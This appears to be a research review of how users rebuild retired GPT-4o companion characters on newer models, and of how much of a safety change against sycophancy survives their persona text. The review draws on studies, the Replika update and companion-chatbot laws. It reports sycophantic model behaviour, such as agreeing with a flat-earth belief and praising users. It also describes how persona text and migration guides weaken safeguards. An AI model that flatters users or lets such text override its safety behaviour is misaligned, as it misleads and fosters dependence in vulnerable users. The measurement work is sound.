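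A software fault caused the incident. The program put the persona text into the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one, so the model still had the whole conversation but not the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive checks made the model lose the character, but the problem did not recur in 46 trials with the persona text in place, including an exact replay of the incident.

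| Persona text in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated checks | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 automated checks | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in the character | 0 of 20 treated Paul as somebody else |
| Missing, then restored for the test message | Automated checks | 10 of 10 answered as Paul |

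A session failed if the agent treated Paul as somebody else, didn't realise that the user was talking to it, or answered with the code meant for automated checks.

In the original incident, the user protested, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and the agent began chatting normally again. Fraile Navarro tried the same correction in the 37 failed sessions, and it restored normal conversation in 13. Most of the companion users in the Toronto interviews similarly repeated a familiar phrase to bring a character back.

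Agents could converse normally without returning to the Paul persona. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona text. Most of the other 17 recovered agents said they were Claude. Fraile Navarro adopted this scoring method after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original method gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. In ten further sessions without the persona text or Paul's name in the user's greeting, all the agents chatted normally and identified themselves as Claude when asked.

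The study covers one model and one faulty program, so its failure rates don't apply to ChatGPT, which adds custom instructions to every conversation. The risk is greater for people who run their own agents, or who paste in the persona text once and rely on the conversation to maintain the character. If they ask the companion who it is and it answers "I'm Paul", they learn only that the model is playing Paul, not how well it does so.

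### What users concluded

Some users report complete success. *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* describes training Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 16,050 conversations with a GPT-4o companion called Luca. The user says "He came back 100%" but describes no test, so the figure expresses delight rather than a measured match. Fine-tuning copies style well, so Luca's new replies may still closely resemble the old ones.

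Other users did not recognise the rebuilt character at all. In *OpenAI is retiring GPT 4o* (2026), a news report reposted on a blog, a user mourns a companion called Avery. "We tried to make 5.2 work, but he wasn't even there," the user wrote, adding that the model refused to acknowledge being Avery. Rob had a milder version of this problem, finding that Claude often began new conversations by saying that it was not Lani. A model could deny being Avery while sounding exactly like him, so a denial doesn't show how close the match is, but it can easily make a user give up hope.

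The Guardian reported in February 2026 that people could copy a companion's memories and quirks to models such as Claude, yet said that nothing compared to GPT-4o. The Chinese users Yuan and colleagues studied disagreed about whether their companions had returned.

Guide writers tend to promise less than an exact match, and one of them, Rob, warns readers not to expect one. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* quotes a guide to moving to Claude. Claude lacked a voice mode like GPT-4o's, so the guide's writers had their companion send them recordings made with a separate speech service. They said, "It's not the same as real-time conversation, but it's HIS voice."

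Rob's verdict is probably the most informative because he tried one character on several services and described what changed. The other verdicts are sincere, but they come from people who used different models, wanted different things and mostly didn't compare old and new replies side by side.

### Why acceptance and likeness come apart

A user who wants the companion back helps the rebuilt character seem like the original. They rephrase a message that got a flat answer, ask the model to stop saying "darling", and overlook a reply that sounds wrong. They may remember one joke that was exactly right even if 10 of the evening's 40 replies were out of character, so their impression may be more favourable than the result of a blind test, which counts all 10.

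The user's history with GPT-4o matters too. Surge AI's evaluators, who talked to it for a study, thought more than half of its replies sounded robotic, while its admirers called it the only model that felt human. Part of that difference must come from which people stay with a model for months, but the months of use probably contribute too. In *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a short ethnography from the week after GPT-5's release, Lin (2025) argues that even a fresh GPT-4o could not have replaced users' companions, because their attachment depended on a history of daily conversation. A user with that history could therefore reject a reconstruction that judges can't tell from the original.

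People's expectations also affect how they judge a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people, who each did three tasks with one of six models. Beforehand, the model was described to them accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. At the start, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of their work. Whether the model met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

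These were short sessions of writing and image-making, so the effect on someone grieving for a companion could be larger or smaller. Still, they suggest that promising a perfect revival may make the first conversation seem better, but the people who had expected too much of their model also lowered their ratings the most. A decent imitation can meet the expectations set by Rob's warning.

Finally, users don't give every trait equal weight. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that people judge whether a changed AI is the same one mainly by the traits they have come to identify it by. If a reconstruction gets nine habits right but misses the way the companion said goodnight, one user may barely notice, while another may feel they are talking to a stranger. A very important trait can also make up for losses elsewhere, as a familiar voice did for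 the guide writers who gave up live conversation. Ru's theory is about robots and remains largely untested, but it fits what happened at Replika. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes users who felt that their companion's identity had changed after the company removed erotic role-play.

Ru also predicts that people will accept a change more readily if they took part in it, which may help explain why someone who trained Luca at home was delighted. What users know about the change should also matter. A researcher could test this by showing people replies from GPT-4o and from a reconstruction, with correct labels for half of them and swapped labels for the other half. Users who judge by the writing would choose the same replies either way. Some of the #keep4o posters Lai studied believe the character can't exist without GPT-4o, and users like them might well choose by the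 label.

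## How much of a safety change survives user instructions

To find out whether a safety change still works, a developer has to measure the unwanted behaviour with and without the user's text. A score for how closely a rebuilt companion resembles GPT-4o can't show whether its flattery has returned along with its jokes.

### Calculating durability

The durability of a safety change, or the share of it that survives users' own text, is:

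durability = (old rate − rate with user text) / (old rate − new default rate)

Each rate is the percentage of replies to the same set of test messages that show the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the old model flattered users in 60% of its replies, the new model does so in 20%, and a user's persona text raises the new model's rate to 40%. The safety change cut the rate by 40 percentage points, and 20 points of that reduction remain with the persona text, so durability is 20/40, or 0.5.

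Suppose that only 2% of users save such text and that everyone sends the same number of messages. The average rate is 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 40% = 20.4%. A developer watching its overall traffic would hardly notice the difference from 20%. Durability for the whole population is 0.99, but the users who saved the text still get only half the protection.

The population figure depends on how many messages those users send. If each sends ten times as many as other users do, they account for about 17% of the traffic, and the average rises to 23.4%. People who work hard to restore a companion are also probably more attached to it than most users, so a change meant to reduce emotional dependence may lose most of its effect among the people it was for.

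The old rate should also account for saved instructions, because many users had them for GPT-4o. If a companion's old text had pushed GPT-4o's rate from 60% to 75%, the fair comparison for that user starts at 75%, and durability is 35/55, or 0.64. The formula is also unreliable for small changes. When a developer has only reduced a rate from 22% to 20%, an error of one point in the rate with user text changes durability by 0.5.

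On OpenAI's fixed test of sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. Persona text would have to nearly double GPT-5's score, to about 0.099, to undo half of the improvement. No published research seems to report the score with a community's persona text in place. The available evidence comes from studies that varied a model's instructions for other reasons.

### FIGS: instructions that reduce sycophancy

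*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system prompt can change how sycophantic current models are. It tested eight models on 500 scenarios. In each conversation, another model played the user, and the two took five turns each. The simulated user reacted to the tested model's answers by repeating a request or pushing back.

In the researchers' running example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline, suspects without evidence that the delay was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. A model can fail by being sycophantic, calling the delay deliberate because the user insists it was, or by being cold, explaining the lack of evidence but ignoring the user's frustration.

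FIGS scores these failures separately. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, without distorting it or taking over the user's decisions. Below, "cold replies" refers to all failures of the second kind, including the many that distort what the user shared and the few that override the user's choices. Another model judged the transcripts, and its labels matched human labels about as well as human labels matched one another.

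With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which a DeepSeek model had failed. Cold replies were rare in every model except Grok. In 94% of the sycophancy failures, the sycophantic passage came after the model's first reply, so a single-message test would have missed most of them.

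The researchers then gave all eight models a prompt that put accuracy first. They also tested a balanced prompt on four models, which kept the rules on accuracy but asked for proportionate warmth and told the model to recognise what the user disclosed.

| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
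| GPT-6 Astra, cold replies | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold replies | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt removed about 89% of the sycophantic failures in both these models. Cold replies became more common in all eight models, although the increase was statistically significant in only five. About half of the cold replies were serious cases, such as an answer that could have been written without the user there.

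The balanced prompt mostly avoided this problem. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models, and none of them gave a cold reply in more than 2 of the 110 scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so these results show what careful wording can achieve on FIGS, and the prompt may do less well elsewhere.

FIGS tested only prompts that lower sycophancy, so it does not show that users can raise it by as much. Developers already train their models to be accurate, so a request for accuracy works with that training, while a request for flattery works against it. The prompts in FIGS were also system prompts, which rank above custom instructions. In the durability formula, the accuracy prompt would give a value above 1, since it makes the new model less sycophantic than it is by default. FIGS does show that the default rate of sycophancy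 depends heavily on a page of text, even in the newest models.

### Instructions that push the other way

ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* describes HumaneBench, a cruder test from late 2025 that did try to make models worse. The organisation Building Humane Technology tested 15 models. All of them behaved acceptably by default, but 10 began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models kept their good behaviour. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) lists exploiting users' attention and building dependency among these harms, which are close to those OpenAI worries about.

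People rebuilding a companion would hardly ever write such a hostile instruction. They ask for a devoted friend, which sounds kind and breaks no obvious rule, so a model that resists the hostile request could still follow the affectionate one. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but it covers the hostile case, which is easier to recognise.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) came closer to testing persona text. They described 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, in 50 to 100 words each, and gave the descriptions to 13 small open models. Each model first filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire about each character, which produced a score for agreeableness. It then played the character while answering 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

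In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also compared the more agreeable half of the characters with the less agreeable half. Their effect size is the gap between the two halves divided by the typical spread within each, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. Among the nine models it ranged from 0.46 to 1.28, with an average of 0.76. (The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, which doesn't match the paper's own results.)

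| Model | Correlation | Effect size | Agreement with no character | Average agreement in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.12 | 36% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 1.28 | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 40% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.33 | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.60 | 39% | 40% |

The last two columns show that in all nine models where agreeableness mattered, playing a character made the model less sycophantic on average than playing none. For Llama, the figures imply that the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with the user roughly 9% of the time and the other half roughly 1%, against 36% for the plain assistant. Almost every character, however nice, was less sycophantic than the default. On this evidence, "warm and accommodating" is riskier persona text than "blunt and sceptical", but adding a warm character to a model need not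 raise its sycophancy.

The scoring may explain part of that surprising drop. Shah and colleagues used software that looked for keywords and phrases to classify replies as agreeing, disagreeing or partly agreeing. A plain assistant tends to write "I agree", which is easy to detect. A character might endorse the opinion just as fully with "Ah, you've a wise head on you", which contains none of the expected phrases. The test also covers only agreement with opinions, many of which have no correct answer, and leaves out praise. It included none of the large models that people use for companions. The largest model tested, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern, with agreeable characters slightly less sycophantic.

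In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy and found no study that asked how people perceived the replies. They also warn that tests using descriptions of the user can confuse sycophancy with personalisation. For example, a companion that suggests writing a letter because the user hates phone calls is adapting to the user, which a safety change shouldn't prevent, but a careless scoring method could count this as a sign that the change hadn't lasted.

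### The same model in the app and through the API

Most researchers test models through the API, while most users talk to them in an app. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 57,000 replies from four chatbots to personal disputes posted on Reddit, without adding any persona text.

The study counted four behaviours: affirming the user's perspective, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and what the researchers call moral sycophancy. They tested for moral sycophancy by describing the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations and checking whether the model told both parties they were in the right. GPT-4o judged the responses for the other three behaviours. The table combines all four.

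| Chatbot | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 points more often in the app, its largest difference, and showed moral sycophancy 24.2 points more often. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, where it sided with both parties in 43.0% of quarrels, compared with 82.3% through the API.

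These totals probably overstate the harm, since affirming someone's feelings or softening a criticism can be appropriate. Moral sycophancy is harder to excuse, because the two parties to the quarrel can't both be right. The design doesn't show which part of the app caused the differences, though company instructions to be friendly are one plausible cause.

To measure durability, all three rates have to come from the same place. If a researcher measured an old model in ChatGPT and a new one through the API, a gap of 24 points could appear even if the weights had never changed. The choice of ChatGPT or the API also affects how large a safety change looks. Klem and Peters cite an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, which held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and scored the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy. The average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5 in ChatGPT,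 and from 1.98 to 0.77 through the API. GPT-5 scored about the same in both, but the improvement looks over a third larger through the API because GPT-4o scored higher there.

The results also make it less clear that an app is the safer place to run a reconstruction. Someone who moves their persona text from ChatGPT to the API could lose a safeguard but get slightly more honest replies.

### Restoring warmth without the flattery

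If warmth and sycophancy always came together, anyone who restored GPT-4o's manner would also undo the safety change. The most prominent evidence that they are linked is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o.

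The warm models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 11 points higher when the user had stated a wrong belief. The gap also widened when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original model corrects them.

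Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style, to check whether the training itself had caused the damage. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, so a standard safety test would have missed the damage. People who train an open model on a companion's affectionate replies are doing something similar, and their model could likewise keep refusing harmful requests while becoming less willing to correct their mistakes.

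Most users write instructions instead of training a model. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently than it did after training. It still fell by up to 14 points in one open model and 12 in another when the user had stated a wrong belief.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations (15,870) and included a version with the original replies. This version did at least as much damage as the warm one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 14 points on a maths test. The researchers conclude that the main problem is training on casual chats and then testing on short factual questions.

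A difference between the two control experiments may explain the disagreement. Ibrahim's cold replies were fresh rewrites by GPT-4o, while Shi's neutral replies were the original ones from an older ChatGPT, and Shi used about ten times as many conversations. Training a model on an older chatbot's answers could plausibly make it worse whatever their tone, though that doesn't rule out further harm from warmth.

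Shi's second experiment suggests that there is one, and that it depends on when a model is warm. The researchers built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone suited the task: warm for emotional support, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine, and direct for maths. One test measured whether a model stayed honest under pressure, and another measured how often it resisted agreeing with the user's stated views.

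| Model | Honest under pressure: before / warm / matched tone | Resisted agreeing: before / warm / matched tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% / 27% / 42% | 3.7% / 3.7% / 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% / 22% / 51% | 6.4% / 6.4% / 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% / 55% / 62% | 4.3% / 5.6% / 5.6% |

Constant warmth made all three models less honest under pressure, by 9 to 23 points, even though the training data now suited the tests. This result fits the *Nature* study better than the title of Shi's paper suggests. Matching the tone to the task did much better on honesty. It also reduced sycophancy in two of the models, but only slightly, as even the best result left the model agreeing about 90% of the time.

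Shi and colleagues also tried eight system prompts, one of which combined warmth with explicit warnings against sycophancy. With the best prompt, GPT-4o mini still gave sycophantic answers 89.0% of the time and Llama 77.2%. The balanced prompt in FIGS did far better, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Perhaps this was because the prompt was longer and more specific, and because newer models follow complicated instructions more reliably.

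Research on steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, also gives some reason for optimism. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering with patterns taken from critical roles made two models less sycophantic, and it cites research arguing that sycophancy consists of several separable parts. Steering requires access to the weights, so only people who run an open model can use it. They would still need to check that the companion kept its voice.

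These studies suggest that warmth tends to bring some sycophancy unless the instructions or training set limits. FIGS provides the best evidence that a current model can be warm without being sycophantic, though it uses a modest definition of warmth. A model passes by noticing that the user is upset and responding to it. Pet names, emoji and declarations of love don't count, though they are a large part of what people want back from GPT-4o. Users could reasonably write persona text that requests all of them and tells the companion to disagree whenever the facts require it. Nobody has measured how well that would work in a romantic character after three months.

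### Defaults and outside controls

Users can easily change a new model's tone, reply length and use of emoji. Probably almost nothing of OpenAI's own changes to these traits survives user instructions, but this matters little because OpenAI didn't make those changes for safety.

It is harder to estimate how much of a reduction in sycophancy survives user instructions. OpenAI treats reduced sycophancy as a default that an adult may explicitly change, and the experiments show that prompts can lower sycophancy a great deal. Evidence that prompts can raise it is mixed. Warm prompts increased errors in some models, but agreeable characters in Shah's study were mostly less sycophantic than the default. Saved memories can add to any increase. Durability seems likely to be somewhat below 1 for many models, but any single figure for ChatGPT would be a guess.

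Rules that OpenAI ranks above users' instructions, such as the one against encouraging exclusive relationships, should hold better, at least when a user's text openly contradicts them. It is less certain how well they hold after weeks of affectionate conversation that never openly contradicts them.

Controls outside the conversation are the most durable, because the user's text can't rewrite them. Suppose, as before, that the old model misbehaved in 60% of risky conversations, and that persona text raises the new model's rate from 20% to 40%. The developer then adds a router that sends 80% of risky messages to a second model, which misbehaves 10% of the time with or without the persona text. The overall rate is 12% without the text and 16% with it, so durability rises from 0.5 to 44/48, or 0.92. This assumes that the text affects neither the second model nor the router's choices, which is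 optimistic, since both receive the conversation.

Such controls protect people only while they stay in the product. Someone who talks to a GPT-4o snapshot through a site such as just4o.chat gets the old model's behaviour without writing any persona text, so the safety training in newer models doesn't affect them. Once the last snapshots close, those users will need a newer model, and the wording of their persona text will start to matter.

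## What developers can do, and the dispute over what they should do

Developers can reduce the need for reconstruction, make the loss of a model easier to bear, or limit the harm a rebuilt character can do. The companion app Replika illustrates the effects of removing a behaviour without preparing users and then partly reversing the decision.

### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave Replika 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Luka, which owns Replika, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, so companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

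Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February, but not those who joined later, return to their original companion. Its chief executive said the company had to give these users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

That compromise was a reasonable way to limit grief, since newcomers had no earlier companion to lose, but it didn't settle matters with the regulator. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 after a long investigation, and that Replika is still banned there. If a developer changed a model to reduce emotional dependence, the same compromise would defeat much of the purpose, because it would return the old behaviour to the people most attached to it.

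In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the removal, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts containing the word "refund" from 3 to 321. Negativity didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the reaction. The data end in February, before Luka restored anything, so they can't show whether the restoration helped.

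### An option to go back

De Freitas and colleagues tested that by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine that their app had just updated. Some read that their companion had turned cold and now rejected them, while others read that it behaved as before. About half of each group also read that the company let users return to the earlier version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

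| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back | Mourning with the option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back removed a little over a quarter of the extra mourning that the cold companion caused. When the companion hadn't changed, the option nearly doubled mourning, perhaps because people began to wonder what the company had altered. So a company might do better to offer a way back only after updates that noticeably change a companion.

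The participants only imagined the loss, and their scenario set no time limit on going back to the old model. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it stayed available for about six months. Temporary access mainly gives people time to prepare, but it uses computing resources and prolongs any behaviour the developer thought harmful.

Another experiment suggests that companies can't avoid the problem by releasing only improvements. Among 302 companion users, imagining a companion that understood language better raised mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. Imagining one that could also love hundreds of other users at the same time raised it to 40.0.

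### Grief after the GPT-5 update

In September 2026 De Freitas and colleagues published a comparison of the Replika update with GPT-5's launch in ChatGPT. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each event. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika update and from 20% to 33% after the GPT-5 launch. The earlier study found a similar share of negative posts after the Replika update but a smaller rise, because it counted about 25% as negative beforehand.

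About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms aren't diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most users. De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly. He also says that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

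The comparison doesn't show that advance notice caused the smaller rise at ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Luka gave no warning. Replika exists for intimate relationships and ChatGPT mostly doesn't, which could explain the difference by itself. Lee and colleagues also note that people knew GPT-5 was coming but had little warning that it would replace GPT-4o.

### Notice and tone controls

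Longer notice gives users more time for the preparations that community guides recommend. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. In 2026 users got two weeks' notice, which is short for someone with a year of conversations to sort. But no study has tested whether longer notice reduces grief, and a three-month countdown might prolong it. Better preparation also helps people rebuild all of the old model's behaviour, including its flattery.

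For the long term, OpenAI has relied on tone controls. ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI can test every combination of these settings because, unlike persona text, their number is limited. Eight styles with three levels each of warmth and enthusiasm, for example, would give 72 combinations. The balanced prompt in FIGS suggests that a developer could write a warm setting that adds little sycophancy, though OpenAI's announcement didn't include measurements of this.

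It is unclear whether the controls satisfy people. OpenAI pointed out that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. The #keep4o movement reported that, in its own survey, GPT-5.2 met the needs of none of the disabled users who relied on GPT-4o. That is weak evidence, because the campaign surveyed its own supporters. But the controls clearly can't bring back Rui or Avery, though they can make a model chattier for someone who missed GPT-4o's style.

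### Planned endings

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) make the most detailed proposals for retiring a companion. They used a language model to find 86,551 posts in five Reddit forums about lost or altered companions, and analysed about 800 by hand.

People who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. One user, who repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a new model, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who had ended the relationship themselves found it easier to move on. The researchers conclude that companies should make endings clear and let users choose them. But someone who decides to leave a companion is already in a different position from someone who loses one, so a clear ending imposed by a company may bring much less relief.

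They suggest four design principles:

- Give the relationship an explicit ending.
- Make room for both mourning and moving on.
- Present role-play as practice for conversations with people.
- Direct users towards human relationships.

Their mock-ups show a companion drawn as a cloud, to suggest from the start that it won't last. When the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship. It then reviews what the user has practised and helps them write to a real person.

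They recommend that companies run the old and new models side by side for a while and offer "sunset modes" in which the companion itself talks about the coming change. They also want companies to provide exports in open, readable formats and to assess how each major update will affect attached users before releasing it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these designs, and that some people may prefer an AI relationship or have nobody to turn to who accepts them. An adult who is happy with a companion could reasonably feel patronised if it proposed a farewell because they had phoned a friend.

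These proposals also conflict with the option to go back. De Freitas's experiment suggests that people mourn less if they can return to the old companion, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that belief in a possible return keeps people stuck. Keeping the old version available until a fixed, published date might avoid both problems. OpenAI set no such date when it restored GPT-4o, so users spent months not knowing when it would be withdrawn. Export tools raise a similar conflict because people can use the exported file either to keep a record or to start another round of repairs.

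### Testing with the community's own setups

Before releasing a safety change, a developer could test it with the persona texts and guides that companion communities publish. Sending 500 test messages to each of twenty public setups, and collecting three replies to each message, would produce 30,000 replies, which is a small job for a company that already runs automated safety tests. The developer could then compare these replies with the old model's and with the new model's default replies to see how well the change holds up for the users most likely to undo it.

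De Freitas and colleagues recommend a related test, with users and psychologists, of whether a companion still seems like itself after an update. A developer could run both tests on the same setups and look for a version that keeps the character without the harmful behaviour.

The test would cover only methods that people have published, and communities might publish less if they thought OpenAI was reading their guides to block the methods in them. A developer could reduce that risk by saying in advance which behaviours it intends to stop, and by allowing requests for pet names and jokes.

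### Checking outcomes instead of instructions

A developer can also check what a companion does, regardless of how the user has set it up. Software could look for replies that discourage someone from seeing their family, for instance, or that respond badly to a mention of suicide. An affectionate character that does neither would not trigger the check.

The main drawback is false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment, or 300 in a million. A check that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would raise about 270 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about 97% of its interruptions would be unwarranted.

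In the #keep4o movement's survey, 79% of those who used ChatGPT for accessibility said OpenAI's safety routing had made it harder or impossible to use. One respondent to the Toronto survey said the changes had removed their "ability to self-manage". Since most alarms will be false, the response should be mild. A companion could keep its name and tone while giving the number of a crisis line, so a wrongly flagged user would lose very little.

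### Whether restrictions protect anyone

Lee and colleagues doubt that guardrails restricting companionship are the best intervention, because the people they interviewed intended to get round the guardrails and rarely ended the relationship. This surprised the researchers, since earlier research suggests that people usually abandon a technology when it becomes harder to use. Interviewees also described benefits that a restriction would take away, including help with trauma and with managing their emotions.

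The interviews can't show that restrictions fail in general. The interviewees came from companion communities and TikTok accounts about AI companionship, so anyone who had lost interest after a few cold replies was unlikely to be among them.

Their own findings are also a good argument for careful defaults. None of the interviewees had set out to start a romance with a chatbot. Several relationships grew out of job applications, writing or role-play, and in some cases the romance began when the model suddenly called the person "wife" or "husband". A model that doesn't do this by default protects people who would never think of changing a setting, even if any determined user can override the default.

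How much protection people need is disputed. Aalto University reports a study in which Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Interviewees often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up, so some of the distress may have begun before they used one.

OpenAI's position has shifted. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would give adults more freedom, while putting safety first for teenagers. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI abandoned its planned version of ChatGPT for adults in March 2026, partly over concerns such as emotional over-attachment.

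### What American law requires of a customised companion

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it is sold for, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT running a persona text for a romantic partner would be unlikely to qualify.

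The duties fall on the operator, whoever makes the platform available to people in California, with no exception for characters that users wrote. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must also say that it isn't. Persona text might tell a companion to insist that it is human, so the safest place for this notice is outside the conversation, where the character can't contradict it.

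Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't specify how reliably a protocol must work, so a court might have to decide whether a company still complies when a popular persona text regularly defeats its protocol.

For adults, SB 243 contains no rule against flattery or emotional dependence. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally, but the final law omits that duty. So if an adult in California restores GPT-4o's flattery with custom instructions, OpenAI isn't breaking SB 243, though other laws may apply.

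Two newer laws go much further for people under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) gives the details of New York's law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor; for services open to children, risk assessments before release, independent audits, and memory and push notifications off by default |
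| New York's companion law | 1 January 2027 | With minors, no flattery, no claim to have emotions or a real relationship, no sexual material, no encouragement of secrecy |

Adam's Law makes memory seeding harder for teenagers, because a companion with memory switched off starts each conversation knowing nothing about them. It also affects adults, because a company that can't establish someone's age must give them the child's version. Under the rules California has proposed for services used through a web browser, stating one's age wouldn't be enough, so some adults may have to show identification or have their faces scanned to keep a companion that remembers them.

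New York's law directly bans chatbots from giving children much of what people try to rebuild. A 16-year-old who writes a persona text for a boyfriend who loves them is asking for something the chatbot is not allowed to provide. The child's request probably wouldn't excuse the company, because the ban covers the chatbot's behaviour towards children. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, warns that several of the banned categories are vague. For example, a chatbot that calls a student's essay "much better" might be encouraging or flattering them.

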